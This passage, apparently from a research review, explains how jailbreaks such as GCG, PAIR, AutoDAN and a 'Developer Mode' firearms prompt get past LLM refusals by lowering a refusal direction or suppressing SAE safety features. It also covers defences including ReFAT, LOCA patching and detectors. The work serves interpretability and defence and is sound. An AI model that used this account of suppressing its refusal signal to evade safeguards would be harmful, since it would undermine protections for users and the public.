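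In the four susceptible models, the jailbreak vectors all had positive cosine similarity with one another, with means between 0.49 and 0.66. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) They were much less similar to two control vectors, one for happiness and one for translating requests into Italian, which did not jailbreak the models. Neither control adds text around the request, though, so some of the similarity among the jailbreak vectors could come from having any added text, whether or not it jailbreaks the model.

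A better test is whether a vector from one attack can undo another. Ball and colleagues subtracted the vector at every token position while the model processed successful jailbreaks that they hadn't used to build it. The success rate without the subtraction was 100%, because they chose only jailbreaks that had worked. They also tried a random vector of the same length, and jailbreak vectors with a harmfulness component removed. The table gives the average share of attacks that still worked, over attacks of the vector's own type and of other types.

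| Model | Random vector | Jailbreak vector | Jailbreak vector without harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 66.2% | 2.3% | 48.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 56.5% | 2.4% | 39.7% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 61.3% | 0.1% | 29.6% |
| MPT 7B | 71.4% | 4.5% | 6.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 80.3% | 0.0% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.3% | 2.5% | 35.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.2% | 14.1% | 35.4% |

Subtracting the GCG vector stopped every jailbreak in the test on both Vicuna models and on Qwen. These included role-play and other readable attacks, even though the vector comes from suffixes that mean nothing to a reader. Conversely, adding jailbreak vectors to harmful requests produced compliance much more often than adding a random vector did.

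The random vector stopped between 15% and 43% of the attacks, so part of the jailbreak vectors' effect comes from disturbing the model. But the jailbreak vectors mostly produced a direct refusal, while the random vector added noise and sometimes led to answers that no longer addressed the question.

### The part of the vector that concerns harm

Ball and colleagues built a harmfulness vector to find out what the jailbreak vectors share. They had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one with similar wording, then took the mean difference in activations between the two. Adding this vector made models refuse harmless questions, so it is at least closely related to the refusal direction, even if recognising harm and refusing turn out to be separate steps.

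In every susceptible model except MPT 7B, the jailbreak vectors pointed away from harmfulness. Successful jailbreaks also lowered the activations' similarity to the harmfulness vector at the end of the instruction, by the most in Vicuna 13B and by much less in MPT. The last column of the table tests whether this fall matters. In six of the seven models, jailbreak vectors without their harmfulness component were far worse at stopping attacks. They still did better than a random vector everywhere, so something else in them contributes. (The two Llama 3 models have the same figure in that column, down to the standard deviation, which may be a misprint.)

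Types of jailbreak that lowered the harmfulness signal more did not consistently succeed more often. Asking for a poem produced one of the largest falls but succeeded on only 33% of requests to Vicuna 13B, while one role-play attack produced a smaller fall and succeeded on 96% of requests to Qwen. The one-direction view may still be compatible with these results, although they look like a serious problem for it. Ball and colleagues averaged the fall over successful attempts only, so the average leaves out poem requests that failed, which may have lowered the signal much less. A jailbreak may also only need to push the signal below some threshold, so that any further fall makes no difference.

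The steering results are also limited evidence, as steering results usually are. Subtracting a vector that points away from harmfulness amounts to adding harmfulness, so a successful transfer could show only that each vector contains enough of this component to cause a refusal. Still, the vectors came from the attacks, so the attacks did on average move the models in that direction. The intervention worked best on Qwen, but it also lowered Qwen's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 16 percentage points, compared with at most 2.8 points for the Vicuna and MPT models.

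### Putting the signal back

A more selective test reverses an attack's change along one direction and leaves its other effects in place. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*. They applied four kinds of attack to 400 harmful requests: GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a fixed set of human-written templates. They claim that such attacks succeed by in effect ablating the refusal feature, their name for the refusal direction.

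They first computed the average shift that each attack caused when it succeeded. In every model, all four shifts aligned with the reversed refusal direction far more closely than with a random baseline. Shifts can align with this direction and still differ from each other, as the invented vectors from earlier show. Suppose one attack moves a harmful request from (6, 3) to (3, 7), and another moves it to (3, −1). The shifts are (−3, 4) and (−3, −4). Each has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the reversed refusal direction, (−1, 0), because both attacks halve the first number. But the cosine similarity between the two shifts is −0.28, because they move the second number in opposite directions.

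Yu and colleagues then edited the activations during successful attacks:

$$h' = h - \hat r \hat r^\top h + \bar r_{\text{harmful}}.$$

The first two terms remove the component along the refusal direction, and the last adds its average value for the same requests without an attack. In the example, (3, 7) becomes (6, 7) and (3, −1) becomes (6, −1). The edit leaves the attack's other changes in place. It disabled nearly all the attacks of all four kinds, which is the strongest evidence that they depended on lowering this one component.

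The edit might instead have made the models refuse everything, as adding the refusal direction did in the earlier work. This seems unlikely, because Yu and colleagues report almost unchanged scores on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of conversational answers. However, they attribute these scores to models with the restored feature in the text but label the condition as ablation in the table, so it is unclear which edit they tested.

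### Training a model to refuse without the signal

If attacks work by removing the refusal feature, a developer could simulate them by removing it during training. Adversarial training normally searches for a damaging input at each step and trains the model to withstand it, which is expensive. The method of Yu and colleagues, ReFAT, skips the search. For about half of the harmful requests in training it deletes the refusal feature from most of the layers, and it trains the model to refuse anyway. With $R$ for the refusal features across layers and $p = 0.5$ for the chance of deletion, the method minimises

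$$-\,p\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log f(y_{\text{refuse}} \mid x,\, H(x) - R)\big] - (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log f(y_{\text{refuse}} \mid x,\, H(x))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log f(y_{\text{help}} \mid x',\, H(x'))\big].$$

Here $H(x)$ stands for the activations on a harmful request $x$, and $x'$ is a harmless request. The last term trains the model to keep answering harmless requests. Training changes the model's activations, so ReFAT recomputes the features every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. After training, the model runs without any deletion.

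The next table gives attack success rates before training, after ordinary refusal training on the same data, and after ReFAT. In the last column, the attacker deletes the refusal feature instead of using a prompt.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human-written | Feature deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 27.1% | 29.9% | 2.1% | 7.1% | 53.3% |
| with refusal training | 28.3% | 29.1% | 1.5% | 7.2% | 50.8% |
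| with ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.5% | 69.7% | 77.4% | 72.9% | 85.6% |
| with refusal training | 57.5% | 43.4% | 50.1% | 15.3% | 70.0% |
| with ReFAT | 16.6% | 21.8% | 28.5% | 6.5% | 21.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 61.4% | 38.4% | 13.0% | 26.2% | 92.8% |
| with refusal training | 54.7% | 29.5% | 11.8% | 9.9% | 44.2% |
| with ReFAT | 11.6% | 8.8% | 6.5% | 9.9% | 18.8% |

Ordinary refusal training accounted for most of the improvement against human-written jailbreaks on Mistral and all of it on Gemma. It helped much less against GCG and PAIR, where deleting the feature added a large gain in all three models. General ability fell slightly. For example, Llama's MMLU score went from 65.9 to 65.2.

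These results fit the claim that attacks remove the refusal feature, but they are weaker evidence for it because models can evidently become harder to jailbreak without being trained against that specific change. Continuous adversarial training, which perturbs the input embeddings without targeting a refusal direction, reduced GCG's success rate on Llama to 11.8%, slightly below ReFAT's 13.3%. A method that perturbs the residual stream more generally reduced it to 9.1%. ReFAT did better than both against PAIR and needed only about a tenth of their extra computation.

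The last column also shows that after ReFAT, deleting the feature no longer disables most of Llama's refusals, so their dependence on a single direction must come partly from how developers train models. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) trains models to refuse through several directions. Prompt jailbreaks reduced the activations' similarity to the first five directions by 10% to 58%, but did not suppress all of them.

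Some GCG prompts still succeeded against ReFAT. Yu and colleagues noticed that these prompts often made the model answer in another language, such as Italian, or in a colloquial dialect. They suspect that the refusal feature, which they computed from ordinary English instructions, misses part of what the model relies on in these cases.

### Many strings, one change

Suppose a GCG suffix, a role-play template and a paraphrase by another language model all make the same model answer the same request. A list of the important tokens in the suffix can't explain why the other two prompts work, because they contain none of those tokens. The fall in the refusal signal explains all three. We can also use it to predict that a new prompt will succeed if it lowers the signal enough, and that a working prompt will fail if something restores the signal. If very different prompts all lower the signal, and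 restoring it stops each of them, the fall in the signal explains more than the tokens do.

A blown fuse is similar. Too much current explains why it blew, whether the cause was a heater or a faulty cable, and knowing only about the heater would not help anyone predict the next failure. The shared explanation is also practical, since one measurement can be used to monitor for many attacks. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes a detector that flags unusual prompts by how the activations align with the refusal direction at each layer.

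The tokens still matter, because they lower the signal. The argument is that the internal description generalises better across attacks, and it holds only to the extent that those attacks cause the same internal change. Restoring one component was enough to stop the attacks that Yu and colleagues tested. The results of Ball and colleagues support a weaker version, in which lowering the harmfulness signal is a large, shared part of what jailbreaks do, but not all of it.

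### What a single projection leaves out

Some attacks act after the point where researchers usually measure the direction. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the opening of the model's reply. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that no single direction predicted well whether a model would then refuse. The best scored 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and steering along the refusal direction restored no refusals under the strong version of the attack. According to *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), steering also works less well on reasoning models when the chain of thought they write before answering stays fixed, because their refusals depend on both that text and the residual stream.

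There may also be more than one direction to measure. *Minionese* (2026) summarises 2025 work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports different directions for 11 categories of refusal, although steering along any of them has much the same effect on behaviour. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) finds evidence for two separate refusal circuits in Gemma-2-9B-IT. A fall along one averaged direction would not show which of these directions or circuits an attack had affected.

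Even where a single direction works well, the projection onto it is one number and may leave out most of an attack's effect. In the invented example, each attack's effect had a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the reversed refusal direction, so only 36% of its squared length ($0.6^2$) lay along that direction. The other 64% could be irrelevant to refusal, or it could include the cause of the drop in the refusal signal.

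The number also hides its own history. Because the residual stream is a sum, the projection at layer $L$ is a sum too:

$$\hat r^\top h_L = \hat r^\top h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big(\hat r^\top \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \hat r^\top \mathrm{MLP}_\ell\big).$$

A fall of 3 on the left could mean that attention heads passed on less of the request, that the attack's tokens added something negative, or that an MLP never received the input that normally makes it contribute. The two attacks in the earlier toy model both ended with a low refusal score, but for different reasons. Arditi and colleagues traced part of the cause, but only for one suffix.

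*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) reports that in a Gemma and a Llama model, harmful prompts were already more similar to the refusal direction than harmless ones in early layers, and the similarity grew with each layer up to the one where the researchers had measured the direction. The researchers infer that a small circuit detects something about the request early on and later layers amplify it. An attack could interfere at any stage, so two prompts could lower the final signal by the same amount by changing different features.

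## The case that each jailbreak changes its own set of features

A fall in the refusal signal doesn't show which features a jailbreak changed. To find out, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues replaced the single refusal direction with a short list of SAE features (*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025).

They built the list in two steps for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. In each layer, they kept the 10 features whose decoder vectors were most similar to the refusal direction. They then used gradients to estimate how much each of these features affected the first word of the reply, and kept the top 20 across all layers. As a check, they multiplied the activations of these 20 features by a negative number and had the models write full replies to harmful requests. The models often complied. Similarity alone was enough to find such features in Llama but not in Gemma.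 Gradients alone did poorly, probably because refusal takes more than one word.

Every feature on the list therefore lies close to the refusal direction. This makes the method good for finding out what the direction consists of, but it would probably miss a mechanism that bypasses the direction.

### Harm features and refusal features

A model may refuse a request about explosives and a request about fraud in the same way but for different reasons. To separate those reasons from the refusal itself, Yeo and colleagues listed features for each of seven categories of harm. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared on every list. They called these the refusal features and called the rest, which varied between categories, the harm features.

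Reversing the shared features caused much more compliance than reversing the category-specific ones, even within the category that the specific ones came from. In Llama, reversing the harm features alone had little effect. That could mean that the harm features are irrelevant, so Yeo and colleagues tested whether they influence the refusal features. They reversed the harm features and measured the share of the refusal features' activation that disappeared:

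$$\frac{A(F_R) - A(F_R \mid \text{harm features reversed})}{A(F_R)}.$$

Here $A(F_R)$ is the activation of the refusal features at the chat-template tokens. It fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, and the probability that the reply would open with "I", as many refusals do, also fell. Reversing a random set of 100 times as many features lowered $A(F_R)$ by 5% and 19%. The harm features therefore help to activate the refusal features.

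The labels depend on how the researchers sorted the features. A feature that detects harm of any kind would also appear on all seven lists, so the method would count it as a refusal feature. The experiment does show that some topic-specific features feed into features shared by all the topics.

Yeo and colleagues then studied jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, a dataset of harmful requests that a language model has rephrased to look innocent. They had GPT-4o rewrite each prompt to make the harm plain again, and kept the cases where the model under study refused the plain version. The table shows how much less the features activated on the jailbreak than on the plain request.

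| Model | Features | Successful jailbreaks | Failed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Refusal | 73% | 18% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Harm | 49% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal | 40% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harm | 10% | 5% |

In both models, the refusal features fell about four times as far when the jailbreak worked as when it failed. This comparison matters because any rewording will change some activations. The harm features fell by half in Gemma but hardly changed in Llama. A successful jailbreak of Llama thus seems to leave most of the evidence of harm in place and to interfere somewhere between that evidence and the refusal features.

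Readable suffixes that present the request as fiction or satire had a similar effect, lowering the refusal features by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. In one Gemma example, a single word that marked the request as fictional caused most of the fall, and reversing the harm features after that word added little to the fall. This would be expected if the word and the harm features act through the same path, although one example can't establish that.

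### Different reasons for the same refusal

Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, traced the refusal direction back to earlier features in Gemma-2-2B-IT. They defined a refusal score as the projection of the last prompt token's vector onto the refusal direction at layer 15. They then computed the gradient of that score with respect to the activations at layer 5, and took its dot product with the decoder vector $v_k$ of each SAE feature:

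$$g_k = \sum_i v_k^\top\, \nabla_{h_i^{(5)}} \big(\hat r^\top h_{\text{last}}^{(15)}\big).$$

The sum runs over the tokens of the prompt. A large positive $g_k$ means that strengthening feature $k$ at layer 5 should raise the refusal score ten layers later.

They tried this on three harmless prompts they had written to lie near the border of refusal. The first asked for a strategy for hugging someone, and its top features concerned sexual content, sexual violence and domination. The second asked how to test a new bacterium in a laboratory, and its top features included ones for death and infectious disease. The third asked how to get a client to pay for a service, and its top features included ones for scams and concealment. The features with the most negative scores for the hugging prompt concerned friendly gestures, greetings and farewells.

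Adding one of the top features made the model refuse, and the refusal usually matched the feature. When asked a question about payment with the scam feature added, the model declined to explain how to scam people. With the refusal direction added instead, it refused the same question but conceded that asking to be paid is legitimate. A commenter on the post pointed out that a model may decide to refuse first and invent a justification afterwards, so the wording of a refusal is only indirect evidence of its cause. But the gradient and the steering still show that quite different features at layer 5 can raise the same score at layer 15.

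So a jailbreak for a request about pathogens may have to act on different features than one for a request about fraud. Lee and colleagues didn't test this. Their study, which began as a two-week project, used three hand-picked prompts and no jailbreaks. They chose layer 5 arbitrarily, and they added features to harmless requests instead of removing them from harmful ones. They also suspected that the gradient would be less informative on prompts the model already refuses, where the score may be close to its maximum.

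### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

Kumar and Ahuja developed a method called LOCA (for "local, causal") that searches for the features that explain why a single jailbreak succeeded. It starts with a plain request that the model refuses and a jailbreak of the same request that works. It then looks for the fewest changes to the jailbreak's activations that make the model's reply begin the way its refusal did.

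LOCA first pairs each token of the jailbreak with a token of the plain request. It pairs the chat-template tokens directly and repeats or skips the request's other tokens until the lengths match.

It then scores every possible change. A change takes one token $i$ and one SAE feature with decoder vector $v$, and moves the token's vector along $v$ to the value it had in the refused request. There are far too many of these to try one by one. In the example that Kumar and Ahuja examine most closely, the prompt has more than 670 tokens and the dictionary more than 125,000 features, which makes over 80 million candidates. LOCA therefore estimates the effect of each change with a gradient:

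$$d(i, v) = \Big[\nabla_{h_{j,i}} \mathrm{KL}(p_o \,\|\, p_j)^\top v\Big]\,\Big[(h_{o,m(i)} - h_{j,i})^\top v\Big].$$

Here $p_o$ and $p_j$ are the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply to the original request and to the jailbreak. The KL divergence measures how far apart they are, and it is zero when they are identical. The vector of the jailbreak's token is $h_{j,i}$, and $h_{o,m(i)}$ is the vector of the token paired with it. The left bracket is the change in the divergence per unit of movement along $v$, and the right bracket is the distance to move. Their product is the predicted change in the divergence from the patch, and the best patch has the most negative product.

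LOCA makes that patch in the running model:

$$\tilde h_{j,i} = h_{j,i} - v v^\top h_{j,i} + v v^\top h_{o,m(i)}.$$

Yu and colleagues used the same kind of edit to restore the refusal feature, but LOCA's patch changes one SAE feature at one token and copies the value from one particular refused request instead of an average. LOCA then recomputes all the slopes, picks the next patch, and repeats until it meets a stopping rule.

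An invented example shows why it recomputes the slopes.

| Candidate patch | Slope | Distance | Predicted change | After the first patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm feature at one token | −0.5 | +1.5 | −0.75 | already patched |
| Similar harm feature at the next token | −0.4 | +1.5 | −0.60 | −0.05 |
| Story feature at a comma | +0.2 | −2.0 | −0.40 | −0.35 |

The two harm features have nearly the same effect, so once LOCA has patched one, patching the other would add little. A method that ranks the candidates only once would patch both, whereas LOCA patches the first harm feature and then the story feature, which makes its explanation shorter.

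The gradient only approximates the effect of a patch, and Kumar and Ahuja compared it with the real effects of 28,000 patches in Llama-3.1-8B. The correlation was 0.81 overall, with the largest errors at layer 3, the earliest they tested. A gradient measured that early is a linear approximation of everything the later layers do.

### How few changes are enough

Kumar and Ahuja drew their pairs from a public set of 10,800 jailbreak attempts, which other researchers had made with 35 methods. They kept only pairs with a refused request and a successful jailbreak, which left 225 test pairs for Llama-3.1-8B and 438 for Gemma-3-27B. To save computation, they evaluated only 140 of the Gemma pairs. The caption to their main results gives 50 requests, so the exact number behind the averages is unclear. The jailbreak methods that work best on a model supply most of its pairs, so the averages describe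 those methods much better than the others.

In Llama, six to eight patches in an early layer were enough on average, and from layer 7 the method restored the refusal's first token in every case. In Gemma-3-27B, the method needed about nine patches from layer 36 onwards. The paper lists a 100% success rate at layer 38 for Gemma-2, but this must mean Gemma-3, because Gemma-2-2B has only 26 layers. Gemma-2-2B needed about 12 patches at layer 10, and Qwen3-8B about 10 at layer 22.

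For comparison, Kumar and Ahuja adapted the methods of Yeo and colleagues and of Lee and colleagues, which were not designed for this task. Both methods mostly failed to restore refusal, even after 20 patches. They average the gradient over all tokens, which makes sense for finding features to steer at every token but not for choosing a patch at one token. Kumar and Ahuja confirmed this in Gemma-2-2B, where their own method did worse when they averaged the gradient over tokens or ranked the patches only once.

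General defences often need far more than six changes. Assogba and colleagues looked for features that shift consistently at the request's own tokens when a jailbreak surrounds it, then moved those features back on every prompt. An effective defence often had to adjust tens to hundreds of features. One fixed set would have to be this large if each jailbreak depended on a few features that differed from one jailbreak to another. However, the interventions also differ in kind, because LOCA chooses each patch using the refused version of the same request, while the defence applies one average correction to new prompts.

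LOCA counts a refusal as restored when the reply's first token, usually a word such as "I", matches the refusal's. In 10% of eligible Llama samples and 5.5% of eligible Gemma-2-2B samples, the jailbroken reply already began with the same word as the refusal, so LOCA had almost nothing to correct. This may happen, for instance, when the model declines at first and then answers anyway. Kumar and Ahuja also had a classifier judge the complete replies for 50 Llama samples after 20 patches, and LOCA still stopped more jailbreaks than the other methods.

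It's less certain that the patches undo what the attack did. At a chat-template token they probably do, since the same token exists in both prompts. But a word in a role-play frame has no counterpart in the plain request, and LOCA gives it the value of whichever request token it was paired with. When Kumar and Ahuja paired the tokens at random, the results were about as good. They suggest that most of the request's tokens carry a similar safety signal, so the pairing matters little. If so, some of the patches make the model refuse by adding a sign of harm where the jailbreak's text never had one, not by reversing a step of the attack.

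### The "Developer Mode" case

The most detailed example uses a prompt that AutoDAN produced for Llama-3.1-8B. The prompt tells the model it is running in a privileged "Developer Mode" and asks how to acquire firearms illegally. Kumar and Ahuja ran LOCA separately at layers 11 and 3. The last column of the table gives the KL divergence after each patch.

| Layer | Token | Text that activates the feature | Change | Divergence |
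|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Template token that names the assistant | Harmful requests | +1.50 | 0.77 |
| 11 | Punctuation in the prompt | Requests for computer code | −1.48 | 0.04 (refusal) |
| 3 | Part of the word "fabricating" | General text, no clear pattern | −0.79 | 4.03 |
| 3 | Template token that names the assistant | Newsletters, cookies, logging in | −0.39 | 2.71 |
| 3 | Punctuation in the prompt | Full stops in text on chemical companies | −0.87 | 0.99 |
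| 3 | Punctuation earlier in the prompt | Full stops in text on chemical companies | −1.20 | 0.77 |
| 3 | Template token that ends the user's turn | Harmless questions | +0.70 | 0.40 (refusal) |

At layer 11, two patches were enough. One raised a feature that is normally active after harmful requests, and the other lowered a feature that is normally active after requests for code. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that the jailbreak both suppressed the model's sign that the request was harmful and made the situation resemble ordinary programming help. A drop in the refusal score alone would give no reason to suspect that talk of developers had activated features for writing code.

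The feature for harmful requests is active at the last tokens before the reply, and it seems close to what the refusal direction measures. The result of patching it would fit the one-direction view just as well, so only the code feature helps tell the two views apart.

The explanation at layer 3 is much harder to interpret. Three of the five patches lower features with no obvious connection to firearms or refusal, at the word about fabricating and at two punctuation marks. The final patch makes the model refuse by strengthening a feature that is active after harmless questions, and Kumar and Ahuja say they have probably misread that feature. They suggest that the prompt's instruction to invent missing information made the request look harmless. But the feature they base this on responds to general text with no clear pattern, so the link is mostly a guess.

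One case can show that a local explanation is possible, but showing that each jailbreak has its own set of features requires comparing cases. Kumar and Ahuja don't report how often the same features appear in the explanations of different jailbreaks. If a few features appeared in nearly all of them, the separate explanations would together form a global one. Earlier work by Yeo and colleagues offers a hint of this. When they made a new list of features for each WildJailbreak prompt, it overlapped by more than 60% with the refusal features they had found using plain requests. That would leave a shared core and a smaller set of features that varies from prompt to prompt.

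### Features that other features hold down

LOCA compares two runs, so it can detect when a feature has become inactive. Most other tools begin with the few features that are active on a prompt. Swain and Dutta argue that some inactive features are important too, because a feature can be inactive either when nothing in the prompt activates it or when the prompt pushes it towards activity but other active features suppress it.

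Suppose a feature for violent crime becomes active only when its total input is above 2. A request for a recipe gives it an input of 1, so it stays inactive. A jailbreak that asks for a violent plan in the form of a short story gives it 6 from the request and −5 from features for fiction, which also adds up to 1. The activation is zero both times, so someone who looks only at activations would conclude that the feature is as irrelevant to the violent plan as it is to the recipe.

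Swain and Dutta tell these cases apart with transcoders, whose negative links show which features suppress which. They measure two quantities for a feature $f$ on a prompt $P$:

$$\alpha_f(P) = e_f \cdot \bar r(P), \qquad \gamma_f(P) = \sum_{s} |w_{s \to f}|\, \bar a_s(P).$$

The encoder alignment $\alpha_f$ is the dot product of the feature's encoder vector $e_f$ with the residual stream, averaged over the prompt's tokens. The suppression strength $\gamma_f$ is the sum of the negative links $w_{s \to f}$ from all active suppressors $s$, each multiplied by the suppressor's average activation $\bar a_s$.

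They combine these with the feature's safety criticality, $\mathrm{SC}(f)$, the share of refusals that flip when they set it to zero. The result is the Counterfactual Activation Potential:

$$\mathrm{CAP}(f) = z_\alpha(f) \cdot z_\gamma(f) \cdot \mathrm{SC}(f).$$

The $z$ terms are the averages of $\alpha_f$ and $\gamma_f$ over refused prompts, expressed as standard deviations above or below the mean of the other features that passed the ablation test. Swain and Dutta multiply the three terms so that a feature scores high only if it matches what is in the residual stream, other features suppress it, and refusal depends on it.

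The formula has two weaknesses. The first is that $\alpha_f$ already includes the effect of suppressors, because they act by writing to the residual stream. In the example, $\alpha_f$ would reflect the total of 1 and not the 6 that comes from the request, and only $\gamma_f$ would separate the jailbreak from the recipe. The second is that two negative numbers have a positive product, so a feature can score high when both its alignment and its suppression are below average. One feature in Qwen3-1.7B has a $z_\alpha$ of −0.83, a $z_\gamma$ of −0.43 and a criticality of 0.79, which gives it a CAP score of 0.28, the fifth highest in that model.

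### Setting the candidates to zero

Swain and Dutta worked with five models of up to 8 billion parameters and about 86,000 prompts from WildJailbreak. They couldn't ablate every feature, so they selected 50 candidates in each model that were consistently more active on refused prompts than on harmless ones. In Qwen3-8B, they chose from the 35,831 features that had been active at all. They then set each candidate to zero on up to 100 refused prompts and had a language model judge the replies.

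Between 78% and 100% of the candidates in each model turned at least one refusal into compliance, but this is an easy test to pass. When Swain and Dutta amplified random features in a later experiment, 5% of refusals flipped. If zeroing an irrelevant feature also flipped 5% of prompts, a feature tested on 100 prompts would have a more than 99% chance of flipping at least one ($1 - 0.95^{100}$).

The size of the effects is better evidence. All 47 of the Gemma-2-2B candidates that passed flipped at least 20% of the refusals they were tested on. The most critical feature in each model flipped between 54% (Qwen3-8B) and 83% (Gemma-3-4B-IT) of refusals. These effects are surprisingly large for one feature, though Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B are base models without chat training. Gemma-2-2B often "refuses" by changing the subject or repeating the prompt, and the judges agreed less often about which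 of its replies were refusals.

Some of the features seem to cover particular kinds of request. Swain and Dutta had Gemini 3.0 Flash interpret ten Gemma-2-2B features from the replies that changed. It linked one feature to requests for confidential information and another to short commands to do something harmful. Zeroing these flipped 85% and 82% of refusals, respectively, while zeroing a feature that covered nearly every kind of harm flipped only 49%. Swain and Dutta explain that other features can compensate for the loss of a general feature but not a specialized one. If so, the features an attacker must suppress depend on what the request is about, as Lee and colleagues' study suggested for refusals of harmless prompts.

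### The same request before and after a jailbreak

Ablation simulates a silent feature, but it doesn't show that jailbreaks silence any. To test whether they do, Swain and Dutta used PAIR to rewrite refused prompts, usually as fiction, technical documentation or teaching material, until the model complied. They then compared each feature's activation and the suppression acting on it before and after the rewriting.

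Swain and Dutta report ten features for each of three chat models, and 20 of the 30 lost activation under the jailbreak. Suppression rose for 19 of those 20. The clearest case is the feature with the highest CAP score in Qwen3-1.7B. Its average activation fell 80%, from 59.6 to 11.9, while its suppression quadrupled. The two highest-ranked features in Qwen3-8B lost 60% and 55% of their activation, and their suppression more than tripled. In Gemma-3-4B-IT, the largest fall in activation was 33%, with a 2.3-fold rise in suppression. They summarise the results as a two- to fourfold rise in suppression for the features that CAP ranks highest.

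That summary fits some models better than others. In Gemma-3-4B-IT, the feature that lost 33% has only the fifth-highest CAP score, at 0.35. The four features with higher scores, one of which scores 9.8, don't appear in the published comparisons.

Part of the fall in activation may also come from the study's design. Swain and Dutta chose prompts on which each feature was especially active, and such extreme values tend to be lower when measured on another prompt, even if nothing suppresses the feature. They also averaged activation over all the tokens of a prompt, so a rewrite that adds many words of scene-setting will lower the average for a feature that responds only to the harmful part. Ordinary rewrites of the same length that fail to jailbreak the model would be a useful control, like the failed jailbreaks in the study by Yeo and colleagues.

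The results for the base model, Gemma-2-2B, also call for caution. Suppression rose between 3.2 and 6.6 times for all ten features tested, but activation on the prompt fell for only three. Greater suppression evidently doesn't guarantee lower activation, since a longer and more elaborate prompt can also increase a feature's activation. Swain and Dutta think some of these features respond to document structure and others matter only once the model starts generating text.

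### Amplifying the suppressors

In their third experiment, Swain and Dutta left refused prompts unchanged and multiplied the activations of a feature's suppressors by two, four or eight while the model wrote its reply. For comparison, they did the same to random active features from the same layers.

| Intervention | Change in the feature's activation | Refusals flipped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
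| Suppressors × 2 | −24% | 9% |
| Suppressors × 4 | −35% | 18% |
| Suppressors × 8 | −42% | 29% |
| Random features × 8 | −6% | 5% |

Amplifying the suppressors flipped nearly six times as many refusals as amplifying random features, and stronger amplification had a larger effect. This is the best evidence that the negative links affect behaviour, because the prompts were not reworded, and rewording could have changed other things. Swain and Dutta conclude that suppressing a safety feature is enough to produce compliance.

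The experiment supports a somewhat weaker claim. The suppressors are also linked to many features other than the safety feature. If they represent fiction or technical writing, amplifying them might make the model more likely to continue a story or a manual, whatever happens to the safety feature. The random features control for a general disturbance but not for this effect. A stricter test would amplify the suppressors while holding the safety feature at its normal activation. If the refusals still flipped, suppression of the safety feature would not be the cause. Even when the experiment amplified the suppressors to eight times their normal strength, 71% of the refusals remained, so amplifying one feature's suppressors is usually not enough to flip a refusal.

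### Why a necessary feature may play no part in an attack

In Gemma-3-4B-IT, Swain and Dutta flipped 83% of refusals by setting the feature with the highest criticality to zero. Yet under the successful jailbreaks, this feature's activation rose by 16%, and the suppression acting on it fell slightly.

Suppose a model refuses when the activations of two features, A and B, add up to more than 8. On a plain harmful request, A is 6 and B is 5, so the total is 11 and the model refuses. Without A the total is 5, and without B it is 6. The model complies in both cases, so an ablation test would show that both features are necessary for the refusal. Now a jailbreak lowers A to 1 and raises B to 5.5. The total falls to 6.5 and the model complies. B is still necessary for the original refusal, but the jailbreak succeeded entirely by lowering A.

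Ablating features on refused requests therefore can't identify what a particular jailbreak changed. It finds the places where an attack could succeed, and each attack may use only some of them. The Llama results of Yeo and colleagues show the same pattern on a larger scale, since the harm features help activate the refusal features but hardly fell when a jailbreak worked. Restoring refusal by patching a feature also doesn't prove that the attack changed that feature. In the example, raising B to 8 would bring the total to 9 and make the model refuse the jailbreak again, even though the attack never lowered B. To show that the attack worked through A, a researcher has to compare the two prompts, find that A fell, and restore A to its value on the refused request. Another jailbreak of the same request could lower B and leave A unchanged, so a different feature would explain its success.

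## Whether tokens can explain success without features

A jailbreak's tokens cause whatever changes inside the model, so tokens and features may be two stages of one process. An explanation could still leave out features if the tokens, and the attention each one receives, were enough to tell successful jailbreaks from failed ones. A user could then learn why a prompt worked by reading a copy with the important words marked.

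Even the best token-level evidence doesn't quite explain success without features. The dominance score that Ben-Tov and colleagues used for suffixes also depends on the vector each token sends, which reflects what the model has already computed at that position. An explanation based on tokens alone couldn't use that vector.

### Equal attention, different outcomes

The simplest explanation of this kind is that a jailbreak works by drawing attention to itself. An invented example shows how this could be true of every jailbreak and still fail to predict which ones succeed. As in the earlier toy model, the model refuses when a score is above 2, and the score is the sum of attention times content. Here a role-play wrapper always receives 70% of the attention.

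| Prompt | Request | Wrapper | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful request | 0.3 × 5 | 0.7 × (−1) | 0.8 | compliance |
| More blatant request | 0.3 × 12 | 0.7 × (−1) | 2.9 | refusal |
| Ordinary request, more alarming wrapper | 0.3 × 5 | 0.7 × 2 | 2.9 | refusal |

Attention is the same in the complying and refusing runs, so the difference in outcome comes from the content that the request and the wrapper send. Attention still affects the outcome, because if the wrapper received only 20% of it, the first prompt would score 3.8 and the model would refuse.

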